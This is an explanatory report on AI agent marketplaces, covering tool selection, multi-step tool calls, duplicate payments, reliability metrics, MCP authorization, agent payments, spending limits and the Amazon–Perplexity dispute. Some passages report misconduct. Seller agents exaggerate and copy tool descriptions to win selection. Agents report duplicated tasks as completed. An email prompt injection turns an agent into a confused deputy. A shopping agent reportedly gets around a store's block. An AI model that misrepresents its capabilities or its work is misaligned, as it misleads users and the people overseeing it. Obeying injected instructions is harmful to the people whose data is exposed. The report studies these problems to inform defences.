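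Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, built a market in which AI agents also wrote the publishers' descriptions. They ran ten real tools, all advertised as sources of Amazon data, on 30 products each to learn which of 360 questions each tool could answer. The best tool answered 92% and four answered none. They then gave each tool a seller agent, instructed only to get the tool selected more often. In each round, the sellers could rewrite their descriptions after seeing everyone's current text and sales. The buyers were Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, which are much stronger than the models in the earlier studies.

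With all five models tested, sellers began advertising data that their tools usually didn't return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers did about as well as before. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, sellers copied their most successful rivals until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then relied on the order of the list, and their success rate dropped from 89% to about 30%, barely better than the 28% they would have got by choosing at random. In a similar market for Instagram data, the success rate dropped from 77% to 40%.

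This is probably close to a worst case. Buyers saw no publisher names, prices or input definitions, and each session ended after the first call, so they couldn't try another tool if it failed. But nobody attacked the market or asked the sellers to lie. Tool descriptions that contain hostile instructions are a further danger.

### Would ratings, plain descriptions or test results fix it?

OpenAI's store forbids descriptions that promote a tool over its rivals, and an open registry could go further by keeping sales text away from the model. Wang tested this by putting each tool's limits, such as its maximum file size, into labelled fields. On tasks where a numeric limit mattered, GPT-5.4-nano picked the capable tool 49% of the time when the descriptions were prose that included praise, and 88% of the time when they were labelled fields without praise. The registry is a better place for the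 fix than the prompt, because a warning in the model's instructions that some tools came from commercial partners changed the choices of only one model in five.

Sellers can still enter false claims in plain fields, though the fields make those claims easier to check. The sellers in Tang and colleagues' study mostly exaggerated facts, such as which product details a tool returned, and a false entry in a field would mislead a buyer just as much.

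Star ratings also affect which tools models choose. In an exploratory experiment, Wang found that ratings reduced the share of picks going to the listing with more sales language by 13 to 42 percentage points, depending on the model. This gives publishers a reason to buy or fake ratings. Usage counts have a different weakness. A tool may be popular only because its description or place in the list makes models more likely to choose it.

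Blankenstein and colleagues propose that a small model filter out the tools that can't do the task, and that software then pick one of the rest at random instead of leaving the final choice to the model. In their test, 99.6% of the tools that passed the filter were suitable, and the filter kept 89% of the suitable ones. This method treats equivalent tools equally, but it picks an excellent tool no more often than a barely adequate one. A publisher could also list the same tool under ten names and have it picked ten times as often as a tool listed once.

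Measured outcomes are the most promising remedy, because a publisher can improve them only by improving the tool or cheating the test. Faghih and colleagues suggest collecting records of how tools performed for other agents, through a trusted third party or a decentralised system. New tools would have no record, so somebody would have to test them first. This can take little work for tools that only read data. Tang and colleagues needed 300 runs to find out what ten tools could actually do, and buyers would have known to avoid four of those tools if a registry had published such results.

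Action tools are harder to test than lookup tools. A registry can look up 30 products repeatedly, but it can't book 30 fillings at a real dental practice to see whether the appointments appear. It would need a test account from the publisher, who could make the test version work better than the one patients use.

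## Chaining actions into a reliable procedure

Most useful jobs take several tool calls, and later calls often depend on what earlier ones returned. In *E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026), an agent took 94 tool calls to arrange an urgent meeting in a simulated company. It looked up who had worked longest in two teams, searched four calendars for the earliest hour when everyone was free, and found the smallest suitable room. It needed those results before it could create the meeting, reserve the room, add an entry to each calendar and set up a group chat.

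An agent handles a chain like this by sketching a rough plan, making whatever calls it can, and passing the results into later calls. It checks the results against the plan and revises the plan if they don't fit. For example, if no room is free at the chosen hour, it has to go back to the calendars.

Tencent's Hy3 made the 94 calls in only 13 turns, because a model can request several calls at once if none depends on another. This saves money, since the model processes the conversation again on every turn. In another task, Hy3 added 38 songs to a user's favourites in a single turn. Grok 4.5 made at most ten calls per turn and used about 1.6 times as many tokens as Hy3.

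### One call at a time, or one program

Suppose the dentist is ill on Tuesday 8 December, and the receptionist asks an agent to move all 20 of that day's appointments. The agent could make each call through the model, which would read every list of free slots and copy a time into the next call. Or the model could write a short program that makes the calls:

```javascript
const patients = await find_appointments({ date: "2026-12-08" });
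const stuck = [];
for (const p of patients) {
  const slots = await list_free_slots({
    from: "2026-12-09",
    treatment: p.treatment
  });
  if (slots.length === 0) {
    stuck.push(p.appointment_id);
  } else {
    await move_appointment({
      appointment_id: p.appointment_id,
      new_start: slots[0]
    });
  }
}
console.log("Could not move:", stuck);
```

`await` makes the program wait for a tool's result, and `for` repeats the indented lines for each patient. `slots[0]` is the first free slot. If every patient can be moved, the program makes 41 tool calls (one to find the appointments, then two per patient), and the model reads only the last line's output.

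*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, 2025) describes how the internet company Cloudflare lets a model chain actions by writing a program. Cloudflare's software turns the tool definitions into functions that the program can call, and gives the model a single tool that runs code. Varda and Pai argue that models are better at writing programs than tool calls because they have seen code from millions of real projects, but only contrived examples of tool calls.

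Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (2025) gives the example of copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting from Google Drive into a customer database. If the model does the copying, the transcript passes through it twice, once as a result and once as an input, which could add 50,000 tokens. A program can copy the transcript without the model reading it, which also removes the risk that the model miscopies it.

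The drop from 150,000 tokens to 2,000 that Anthropic reports comes largely from loading only the tool definitions the task needs. Tool search can save those tokens without a program, so the figure overstates what the program itself contributes. In an outside comparison by AIMultiple, programs used 78.5% fewer input tokens but 2.2 times as many output tokens, because the model had to write the code. The total still fell by 77%.

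A program can save time by going through a loop without waiting for the model to decide on each step. When Zheng and colleagues let agents write programs, the average number of turns per task fell from 14.9 to 9.9.

**Inspection.** When a model makes separate calls, the host can show the user each action, with its actual values, before it happens. A program that chains the calls is easier to read as a whole, but it doesn't show the actual values, such as which patient will get which appointment slot, until it runs. In Cloudflare's design, the code has no internet access and every tool call goes back through the host, so the host can still block a call. The host also holds the access keys, so the code can't leak them. Anthropic warns that running code written by a model requires secure isolation, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need.

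A program also handles only the cases its author anticipated. If one patient's record says "never on Thursdays", a model reading the record would probably notice, but the program above would ignore it. For this job, I expect two programs to work better than one. The first program would propose 20 moves, the receptionist or the model would review the list, and the second program would carry them out.

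A later version of Code Mode makes inspection harder for a store's reviewers. According to InfoQ (2026), it fits more than 2,500 operations into about 1,000 tokens by having the agent search for operations and then write code that uses them. This design is close to the combination of search and a "generic executor" that OpenAI's plugin store forbids.

### Carrying state from one call to the next

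A chain often has to refer to something unfinished, such as a shopping basket or the slot that the dentist's server was holding. Under the 2026 version of MCP, the model does this by copying an identifier, called a handle, from one call to the next, and the protocol treats the handle like any other text.

*Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) explains why the older, hidden sessions worked badly. ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, so a basket tied to the session would be lost before the next call. Most desktop hosts opened one session when the program started, so separate conversations could share a basket. Server developers couldn't tell which would happen.

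Handles also let agents share some things and not others. Suppose several agents are shopping for one order, each on a different website. They need the same basket but separate browsers. Sessions don't allow this, because agents share either everything in a session or nothing. With handles, the agent in charge gives the others the same `basket_id`, and each of them creates its own `browser_id`.

The model can still lose a handle or copy it wrongly. Alexander thinks current models copy identifiers reliably, and sees more danger in hosts that summarise a long conversation to save space, since the summary may omit the handle. A tool that lists the user's open baskets would let the model recover. Model Context Protocol also advises servers to state in the tool's description how long a basket lasts, and to return an error saying so if the basket has expired. The model can then create a new basket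 instead of retrying the old one.

### How small failure rates add up

If the steps of a chain are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a chain of k steps succeeds with probability p^k. If the agent has a 95% chance of moving each patient correctly, its chance of moving all 20 correctly is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

An agent that notices its failures can do much better. Let d be the probability that it notices a failed step, and s the probability that the step succeeds in the end. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)d, it fails and the agent notices, which puts the agent back where it started, with probability s of succeeding from there. So

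s = p + (1 − p)d × s

and solving for s gives

s = p ÷ (1 − (1 − p)d)

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, s is 0.95 ÷ 0.96 ≈ 0.99, and the chain of 20 succeeds about 81% of the time.

| Share of failures noticed | One step succeeds | All 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0% | 36% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 59% |
| 80% | 99.0% | 81% |
| 95% | 99.7% | 95% |

Noticing and retrying 80% of failures therefore helps about as much as reducing the failure rate per step from 5% to 1%, which would give the chain an 82% success rate. The formula allows unlimited retries, but one retry per step is enough to reach 79%.

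The steps in a real chain are seldom independent. Suppose the agent assumes that the dentist will be back on Wednesday, when she is away all week. It may move all 20 patients to days when nobody can treat them, while the booking system confirms every move. If this happens in 5% of runs and nothing else goes wrong, the whole job succeeds 95% of the time, instead of the 36% expected if each move had an independent 5% chance of failing. The average is still one misplaced patient per run, but they now come 20 at a time. Retrying is also much less useful, because an agent that checks its work against the same wrong assumption will miss the error.

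The formula also assumes that a failed attempt has no lasting effects. In an E-Bench task based on a mobile game, Hy3 had to mark a friend with a star. It misread a label in the tool's definition and set the star in the wrong direction, as if the friend had starred the user. It later checked the record and set the right field, but never cleared the wrong one. After 46 calls, it had passed seven of eight checks but failed the task because of the leftover change.

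### When trying again does harm

An agent may also mistake a success for a failure. Suppose it sends a payment request and gets no reply in time. The request may have been lost, it may still be on its way, or the payment may have gone through and only the reply was lost. The agent can't tell these cases apart, and in the last two a second payment would be a duplicate.

In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) deliberately caused failures like these in six simulated services, including billing, email and social media. A record of everything the services did showed when an action had happened twice. Nine models were tested in 25,930 attempts. In all but one experiment, the instructions told agents to do everything exactly once. The table gives results for the six strongest models.

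| Fault | Share of attempts with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| The request was delayed and arrived later | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The models nearly always handled a lost reply correctly by checking whether the action had taken effect before repeating it. With a delayed request, the same check found nothing, so the models sent another request and both took effect. Among the newest models, GPT-6 Astra duplicated 25% of delayed requests and Claude Opus 5.5 duplicated 68%. These rates apply once a fault has occurred, so they don't show how often duplicates happen in ordinary use.

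Li proves that checking can't solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always finishes the job within ten minutes when the first request is lost, which means it must send a second request within that time. If the first request is instead delayed for more than ten minutes, every check during that time looks the same as if the request had been lost. The agent therefore sends the second request here too, and both take effect.

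Waiting longer helps only if the delay is short and predictable. When delayed requests always arrived after 90 seconds, software that waited two minutes before checking completed 99% of tasks exactly once. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited an hour got only 84% right, and tasks took 50 simulated minutes on average.

The better solution is the idempotency key in the `book_appointment` definition, a label that stays the same when the agent retries so that the server can recognise the repeat. When Li made every service accept these keys, the duplicate rate across four models fell from 61% to 9% for delayed requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice. Agents used the keys in 98% of attempts without special instruction. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the original key produced a duplicate.

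The duplicates that remained came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried, for example by adding "-retry1". The host should therefore create the key and keep it the same for every retry. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes calculating it from the agent's identity, the type of action, its inputs and the current block of time. However, a retry that falls in the next block would get a new key and could repeat the payment. Two identical payments that the user intended could also get the same key, and the server would then ignore one. A random key, saved before the first attempt, avoids both problems.

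Some actions don't need a key because repeating them has no further effect. For example, moving an appointment to 14:00 twice leaves it at 14:00. If an action isn't safe to repeat and the service doesn't accept keys, the agent should ask a person. Li found that agents duplicated fewer actions when they couldn't check the result (13%) than when they could (about 30%), mostly because agents that couldn't check asked a simulated operator for help instead of trusting a misleading check.

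Hosts can also cause duplicates. Ordinary software often automatically retries failed requests, and when Li added this behaviour, the share of tasks done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. Users can't rely on agents to tell them about duplicates, since agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the attempts in which they had duplicated something.

### Succeeding every time

Even without faults in the network, an agent may do a job correctly on Monday and get the same job wrong on Tuesday. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. If an agent succeeds in c of n recorded attempts, the estimate for that task is

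pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The score for a test is the average over its tasks.

The older measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task. Its average success rate is 75%. Its pass@3 is 100%, since any three of those attempts include a success, but its pass^3 is about 36%, since only 20 of the 56 possible sets of three contain no failures.

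Pass@k makes sense for answers that somebody can check, such as a program with a set of tests, because the user can discard the failures and keep the success. But when an agent takes actions such as cancelling flights, each attempt changes something, so the user needs the first one to be right.

The average gives the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass^k adds information about how predictable the failures are. For example, two agents could both average 75%. If one always succeeds on three-quarters of the tasks and always fails on the rest, its pass^3 is 75%. If the other has a 75% chance on every task, its pass^3 is 42%. A company can find out which tasks the first agent fails and give those to people, but it would have to check all of the second agent's work.

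τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on average but succeeded in all eight attempts on fewer than 25%. If every task had been equally hard, the figure would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so the model was reliable on some tasks and unreliable on others.

E-Bench applied the same kind of test to 11 models from 2026. Its 323 tasks take place in simulated versions of a game, a music service and a meeting system. Each model tried every task three times, and an attempt succeeded only if the final database matched the expected one exactly. Zheng and colleagues first limited agents to the product's own tools, then repeated the test with agents that could also write programs to call those tools. The table shows the three best models and the weakest.

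| Model | Average | All three attempts | Average with code | All three with code | Cost per task, without → with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 58.8% | 77.6% | 65.8% | $0.63 → $0.19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 66.9% | $1.79 → $0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 50.8% | 81.1% | 68.7% | $3.40 → $0.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.5% | 17.3% | 47.7% | 25.4% | $0.03 → $0.02 |

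Writing code improved every model's average score and made the work cheaper. It helped most with tasks that involved filtering or collecting a lot of data, which a loop does without missing anything, and least when the agent had to make an exact judgement about a limit or a ranking.

The two halves of the table may not cover the same tasks. Opus 4.8's unrounded score for all three attempts with code is 68.66%, which matches 195 out of 284 tasks but no whole number out of 323. Several other scores with code also fit 284 tasks. Code still helped when Zheng and colleagues compared both conditions on a common set of 265 tasks. Opus 4.8's average rose from 69.3% to 79.9%, and its score for all three attempts rose from 52.5% to 66.0%.

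The absolute scores are less informative about ordinary work because the researchers removed tasks that a weak model found easy. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which would probably score higher.

A higher average doesn't guarantee consistency, though. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task in two tests. Over two years of releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. Their measure of reliability combined consistency with other qualities, such as how well an agent copes with faults. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Many were also still sensitive to how a request was worded, so "cancel my subscription" might work when "end my plan" didn't.

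One of the two tests was the airline section of τ-bench, where an earlier study had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and the models scored much higher on these than on all 50. Some of the unreliability in older τ-bench results therefore came from faulty tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the reliability an agent needs depends on whether a person checks its work. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be a useful assistant if someone approves each result, but may be unacceptable if it acts alone. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

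## Giving an agent accounts, permissions and money

An agent that has found the right tool still needs the service to accept its calls. Before moving an appointment, the dentist's server has to check whose appointment it is and whether that patient has let this host act for them. If the practice charges for late changes, somebody also has to pay.

The crudest solution is to give the agent the patient's password. The agent can then use everything in the account, including things it doesn't need, and the patient can revoke that access only by changing the password. Most large services offer delegated access instead. The user approves a limited set of permissions, and the host gets a temporary pass.

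### Access without the password

MCP's rules for this build on OAuth, the standard behind the familiar web pages that ask whether an app may see your calendar. In the flow that Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out, the patient's first call goes like this:

1. The host sends a request without a pass. The server refuses with the code 401 and indicates where to sign in. It should also name the scope that the request needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `appointments:read`.
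2. The host opens the patient's web browser at the authorization server, the program that handles sign-in. The dentist's supplier may run it, or leave it to another company.
3. The patient signs in there and approves the scope. The host never receives the password.
4. The browser brings a one-time code back to the host, which exchanges it for an access token, a long string that represents the approval.
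5. The host attaches the token to every request. The dentist's server checks that the token is valid, hasn't expired, was issued for this server and covers the call.
6. Once the token expires, the server answers 401 again. The host can renew it without bothering the patient if the authorization server has issued a refresh token, but not every server does.

The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that looks after MCP, explains that the authorization server determines what access to grant, while the MCP server checks the token and also applies its own policy.

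If the agent later needs to move the appointment, a read-only token won't be enough. The server should return a 403 error listing every scope the operation needs, and the host can then ask the patient to approve a broader token. This keeps the first approval small but causes more interruptions, and people who see many consent screens tend to stop reading them. The problem is worse for agents that work for hours after the user has left, which is why the Agentic AI Foundation considers renewable tokens and step-by-step permissions particularly important for them.

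Scopes are also coarse. A token for `appointments:write` probably lets its holder move any of the patient's appointments, even if the patient only asked about Tuesday's. The server can't determine from the token whether a particular call is what the patient wanted, so either the host has to check that or the server has to define much narrower scopes.

### The confused deputy

A program with authority can be led to use it for someone who has none. The programmer Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988, after a case involving a compiler, a program that translates code. The compiler had permission to write in a protected directory because it kept statistics there, but the directory also held the billing records. A user with no right to change those records could make the compiler overwrite them by giving the billing file's name as the place to save its output.

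An agent with a valid token can easily make the same mistake. If an email contains instructions to forward the patient's appointments to a stranger (prompt injection) and the agent follows them, its request carries a valid token with the right scope, so the server has no basis for rejecting it.

The deputy can also be an MCP server. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a go-between server that connects many hosts to another company's service, using one identity for all of them. The other company remembers that the user has approved the go-between and may skip its consent page next time. A hostile host could then exploit an approval the user gave to a different host. To prevent this, the go-between must keep its own record of which hosts each user has approved, and show a page that names the host and the permissions before sending the user to the other company.

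A server must refuse any token issued for a different server and must not pass it along. Otherwise a token for a harmless weather service might give access to a more valuable service, whose logs would record the wrong caller.

### What changed in July 2026, and what didn't

Besides removing sessions, the July revision of MCP tightened the sign-in process. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening*, a security vendor's commentary, explains that MCP needs this more than most systems do because one host may be registered with a dozen authorization servers, many of which it discovered while running. Without breaking any encryption, an attacker could make a reply appear to come from a different server, and the host could then send the attacker a one-time code for the patient's bank.

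Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the fixes. Authorization servers should now include their names in their replies. Before a host uses the authorization code, it must compare any name in the reply with the one it recorded. It must also store its credentials for each authorization server separately and never use one server's credentials with another.

The revision also discourages hosts from registering themselves automatically with every new authorization server. The preferred method is for the host's maker to publish a description at a web address and use that address as the host's ID. Automatic registration still works, and under the protocol's new policy it can't be removed for at least twelve months.

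The check on names has a gap because servers "should" name themselves but don't have to. If a server neither names itself nor advertises that it will, the host proceeds anyway. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

The rules also leave many decisions to each server, which matters more for a marketplace. Authorization is optional, so a server may conform to MCP and accept calls from anybody. Servers that run on the user's own computer get their credentials from that computer instead of through this process. Each publisher chooses its own scopes, so `appointments:write` might allow rescheduling at one practice and cancelling everything at another. The specification also lets whoever runs the authorization server decide how it works. A scope that permits purchases doesn't, by itself, limit their number or total cost.

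### Buying one API call

Many publishers will want payment. API sellers usually have a developer open an account, enter a card number and receive a key. This works when the developer knows about the service in advance, but not when an agent has just found the service and needs to spend one cent.

x402, a protocol that Coinbase introduced in May 2025, removes the account. It takes its name from 402 "Payment Required", a code that the web's designers reserved decades ago and hardly anyone used. Suppose the receptionist's agent, while moving the ill dentist's 20 patients, wants to know how long one of them needs to reach the practice. It asks a travel-time service, which answers with code 402 and a price. Shortened, and with a name in place of the long account address, the price request looks roughly like this:

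```json
{
  "x402Version": 2,
  "accepts": [
    {
      "scheme": "exact",
      "network": "eip155:8453",
      "asset": "USDC",
      "amount": "10000",
      "payTo": "travel-time-service",
      "maxTimeoutSeconds": 60
    }
  ]
}
```

`exact` means a fixed price. `asset` is the currency, here USDC, a digital token that its issuer aims to keep worth one US dollar. The amount is in millionths of a dollar, so 10000 is one cent. `network` identifies the blockchain (a shared public ledger) that will record the payment. `payTo` is the seller's account, and the last field limits how long the buyer has to complete the payment.

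The agent's wallet, software that holds its money and signing key, compares the price with the agent's budget. If the purchase is within the rules, the wallet signs a permission to transfer one cent to that account, and the host repeats its request with the signature attached. The seller, or a payment company working for it, checks the signature and balance and collects the cent. The seller then returns the travel time with a receipt that identifies the transfer on the ledger.

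The signed permission contains a number that works only once, so the seller can't collect on it twice. But an agent that gets no reply and signs a new permission may still pay twice, just as it may when it retries a request with a new idempotency key. The receipt shows that the money moved, but not that the travel time was correct. Card payments come with a procedure for disputing a charge, but a transfer like this is final unless the seller agrees to refund it.

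It's hard to tell how much agents buy this way. When the developers of x402 announced its second version in December 2025, they counted more than 100 million payments. In March 2026 CoinDesk, a news site about digital currency, cited figures from the analytics firm Artemis showing only about $28,000 a day in traffic, much of it tests and artificial activity. Both can be true, because a payment may be worth a fraction of a cent and a developer can pay itself repeatedly. Both figures are also old for such a new system. I'd give little weight to any transaction count from a company that earns money on payments, unless it also reports the value of those payments and the number of independent buyers.

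### Proving what the buyer approved

Nobody will argue about what the buyer meant over a one-cent lookup, but they might over a $38 box of gloves in the wrong size. Two protocols from September 2025 approach this problem differently.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records approval in signed statements called mandates. In the version Google first published, a buyer who is present signs a cart mandate, which fixes the items, the price and the seller. The seller signs the cart too, so it can't change the price afterwards. A buyer who will be away signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as "nitrile gloves, medium, under $40, before Friday", and the agent may complete a purchase that meets them. The card network and the bank receive a separate payment mandate, which records that an agent was involved and whether the buyer was present.

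The buyer signs the mandate with a key they control, for example on a phone, and any later change to the text invalidates the signature. A bank can therefore check what the buyer agreed to without relying on the agent's report. A signature doesn't make the instructions clearer, though. If the receptionist forgot to write "medium", a box of extra-large gloves still satisfies the mandate.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, focuses on checkout. The host asks the seller to open a checkout, then shows the buyer the items, delivery options and total the seller returns. When the buyer confirms, a payment company issues a token that works only for this seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time. The host gives the seller this token instead of the card number, and the seller charges it and handles the order as usual.

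This token limits the damage from theft well, since a thief could hardly use it anywhere else. It is weaker evidence of what the buyer wanted. In a dispute, the seller can produce the order and the host can produce its record of the click, but there is no statement signed by the buyer. AP2's cart mandate would settle such a dispute faster, though buyers, sellers and banks would have to support a more elaborate system.

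### A budget, and the most it can lose

Suppose the dental practice lets its agent spend up to $40 per purchase and $100 per day, with three sellers: a supplier of gloves and instruments, a text-message service and the travel-time service. On Friday 4 December, the agent proposes five purchases in this order:

| Proposed purchase | Spent so far that day | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gloves from the supplier, $38 | $0 | Allow |
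| The same gloves again, $38 | $38 | Allow |
| Instruments from the supplier, $45 | $76 | Refuse, because it exceeds $40 |
| Text messages, $30 | $76 | Refuse, because the day's total would be $106 |
| Gift card from an unlisted shop, $20 | $76 | Refuse, because of the seller |

The second order is probably a mistake, but no rule blocks it. A budget limits how much an agent can waste but doesn't ensure that a purchase is sensible.

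The most the practice can lose in a day is $100. The per-purchase limit doesn't lower that figure, since the agent could make two purchases of $40 and one of $20, and neither does the list of sellers. What the list does is decide who could end up with the money, which matters a great deal when someone asks for a refund. (If one of the listed sellers is itself a marketplace, the list protects very little.)

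The total loss depends on how soon somebody notices:

largest loss = daily limit × number of calendar days on which the agent can spend

Suppose the agent goes wrong at 18:00 on a Friday, having bought nothing that day, and the receptionist stops it at 9:00 on Monday. Those 63 hours span four calendar days, so the practice could lose $400 under the $100 daily limit. With only the $40 per-purchase limit and one purchase a minute, it could lose 3,780 × $40 = $151,200. Adding a limit of $250 in any seven days would reduce the worst case to $250. A limit that reset at a fixed time each week would be weaker, because an agent could spend the full amount just before the reset and again just after. Even the daily limit lets an agent spend $200 in the few minutes around midnight.

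These figures hold only if the wallet or the payment company enforces the limits. An instruction in the model's prompt isn't enough, because the model may misread or lose it. The wallet must also set money aside before each payment. Otherwise, if $60 remains and the agent starts two $40 purchases at the same time, both could go through and exceed the limit by $20. The agent also shouldn't have any other way to pay. A free trial passes every rule in the table because it costs nothing at first, but if the agent signed up with the practice's ordinary card, the renewals will be charged to that card and won't count against the budget.

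### Does the shop have to agree?

A token and a budget record what the customer allows an agent to do, but the shop may object. In a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, courts have had to decide whether the customer's permission is enough without the shop's.

The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the release that it didn't want such agents in its store. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it. Whether Perplexity did so knowingly is in dispute. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter written on Amazon's behalf that October, Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of refusing to operate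 transparently. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

In practice, Amazon and Perplexity disagreed about how the agent should identify itself. Browsers normally send websites a short line of text that identifies the software. Perplexity chose not to use that line to disclose that an agent was at work, so Amazon couldn't easily keep the agent out.

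In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued, though the judge had indicated that the decision was close. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet browser entered the accounts with customers' permission but without Amazon's. A higher court, the Ninth Circuit, suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

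The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. When a customer gives the Assistant a task, it sends screenshots of the page in the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Those servers never contact Amazon's. Writing for three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, Smith (2026) held that the customer therefore accesses Amazon with the help of the Assistant, which is a tool, not a person. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary customers criminally liable as accomplices to the intrusion.

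The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called this the right result legally and technically. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and described Perplexity's tool as "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports. I have found no later ruling.

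The decision concerns only a temporary order, two computer-access laws and one technical design, so it does not establish that agents may shop anywhere. Smith leaves open whether a company with more control over its agent would be accessing the shop itself. An agent that browses from its maker's own servers might qualify, since those servers would contact the shop directly. The opinion also leaves Amazon free to regulate its store through its terms of service.

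Amazon is now relying on those terms. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that draws on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. It had also just blocked Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords.

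Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is partly fair when an agent imposes costs or risks that a service never agreed to. But a delivery app lists the restaurant to the public, whereas a shopping agent acts for a customer whose account already gives them the shop's permission to buy there. Safety also isn't Amazon's only interest, since it sells its own agents and complains that outside agents bypass its personalised pages.

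An MCP server avoids most of this quarrel. By publishing tools, the dentist's supplier has agreed that agents may call them, and by signing in, the patient agrees too. An agent that books through the practice's website with a browser has only the patient's agreement. That is a real advantage of specialised tools, and one that success rates don't measure. (Even two agreements may not be enough. The 20 patients whose appointments the receptionist's agent moves haven't agreed to anything.)

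### Should an agent carry an ID?

Amazon wanted to know when a visitor was an agent. A shop might also want to know which agent it is and who is responsible for it. MCP doesn't provide that, because a host doesn't have to give its name, and nobody verifies the name if it does.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed an identifier for each running instance of a system, such as one agent working on one task. Others who deal with the instance could use the identifier to look up information such as whether anyone has certified the system or whom to contact after an accident. A model's name wouldn't be enough, since thousands of copies of the same model may be acting for different people at the same time.

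In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) make IDs part of a larger scheme. One part ties an agent to an accountable person or company, and another certifies facts about how the agent behaves. They also discuss ways to report incidents and undo an agent's actions. If a strange agent cancelled 20 appointments at the dental practice, the supplier might then be able to block that agent, find the person responsible and restore the bookings, without shutting out every patient who uses the same host.

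The privacy objection is serious. If an agent shows the same ID everywhere, a pharmacy, a bookshop and a political group can combine what they know about its owner, even if the owner never gave any of them a name. An ID also makes it easier to exclude agents or charge them more, as Perplexity had reason to fear.

A well-designed ID can reveal much less. An agent could use a different identifier at each shop and prove only that someone is accountable for it, while a trusted third party keeps that person's name and discloses it under a court order. This makes it harder for shops to track the agent, but it also creates a valuable list of names that the third party could leak or a government could demand. I think the ID required should depend on the action. Reading a public price list needs no ID, and a shop that ships gloves already needs a name and address. The hard cases are in between, such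 as an agent that makes thousands of anonymous requests and slows down a small service.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

No court has settled who pays when an agent makes a bad purchase, but existing rules suggest that the buyer will usually bear the loss at first. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed it. If a dental practice gives its agent a budget and the agent mistakenly orders extra-large gloves, the practice has therefore probably bought them. Its best hope of a refund is the seller's returns policy. In the European Union, consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days, but this right doesn't cover businesses such as dental practices.

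US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. That limit may well apply if a thief steals the agent's payment token. But if the cardholder set up the agent and it misinterpreted the order, the bank can argue that the purchase was authorised.

| What happened | Who probably bears the loss at first | Evidence that could shift it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent bought the wrong item within its limits | The buyer | A mandate or order showing that the buyer asked for something else |
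| The wallet allowed a purchase above the limit | The buyer, with a claim against the wallet's provider | The limit as the buyer set it |
| The seller sent something other than what it listed | The seller, if the buyer can dispute the payment | The cart that the seller confirmed |
| An outsider stole the payment token | The bank or seller, for most card payments | Records of where the token was used |

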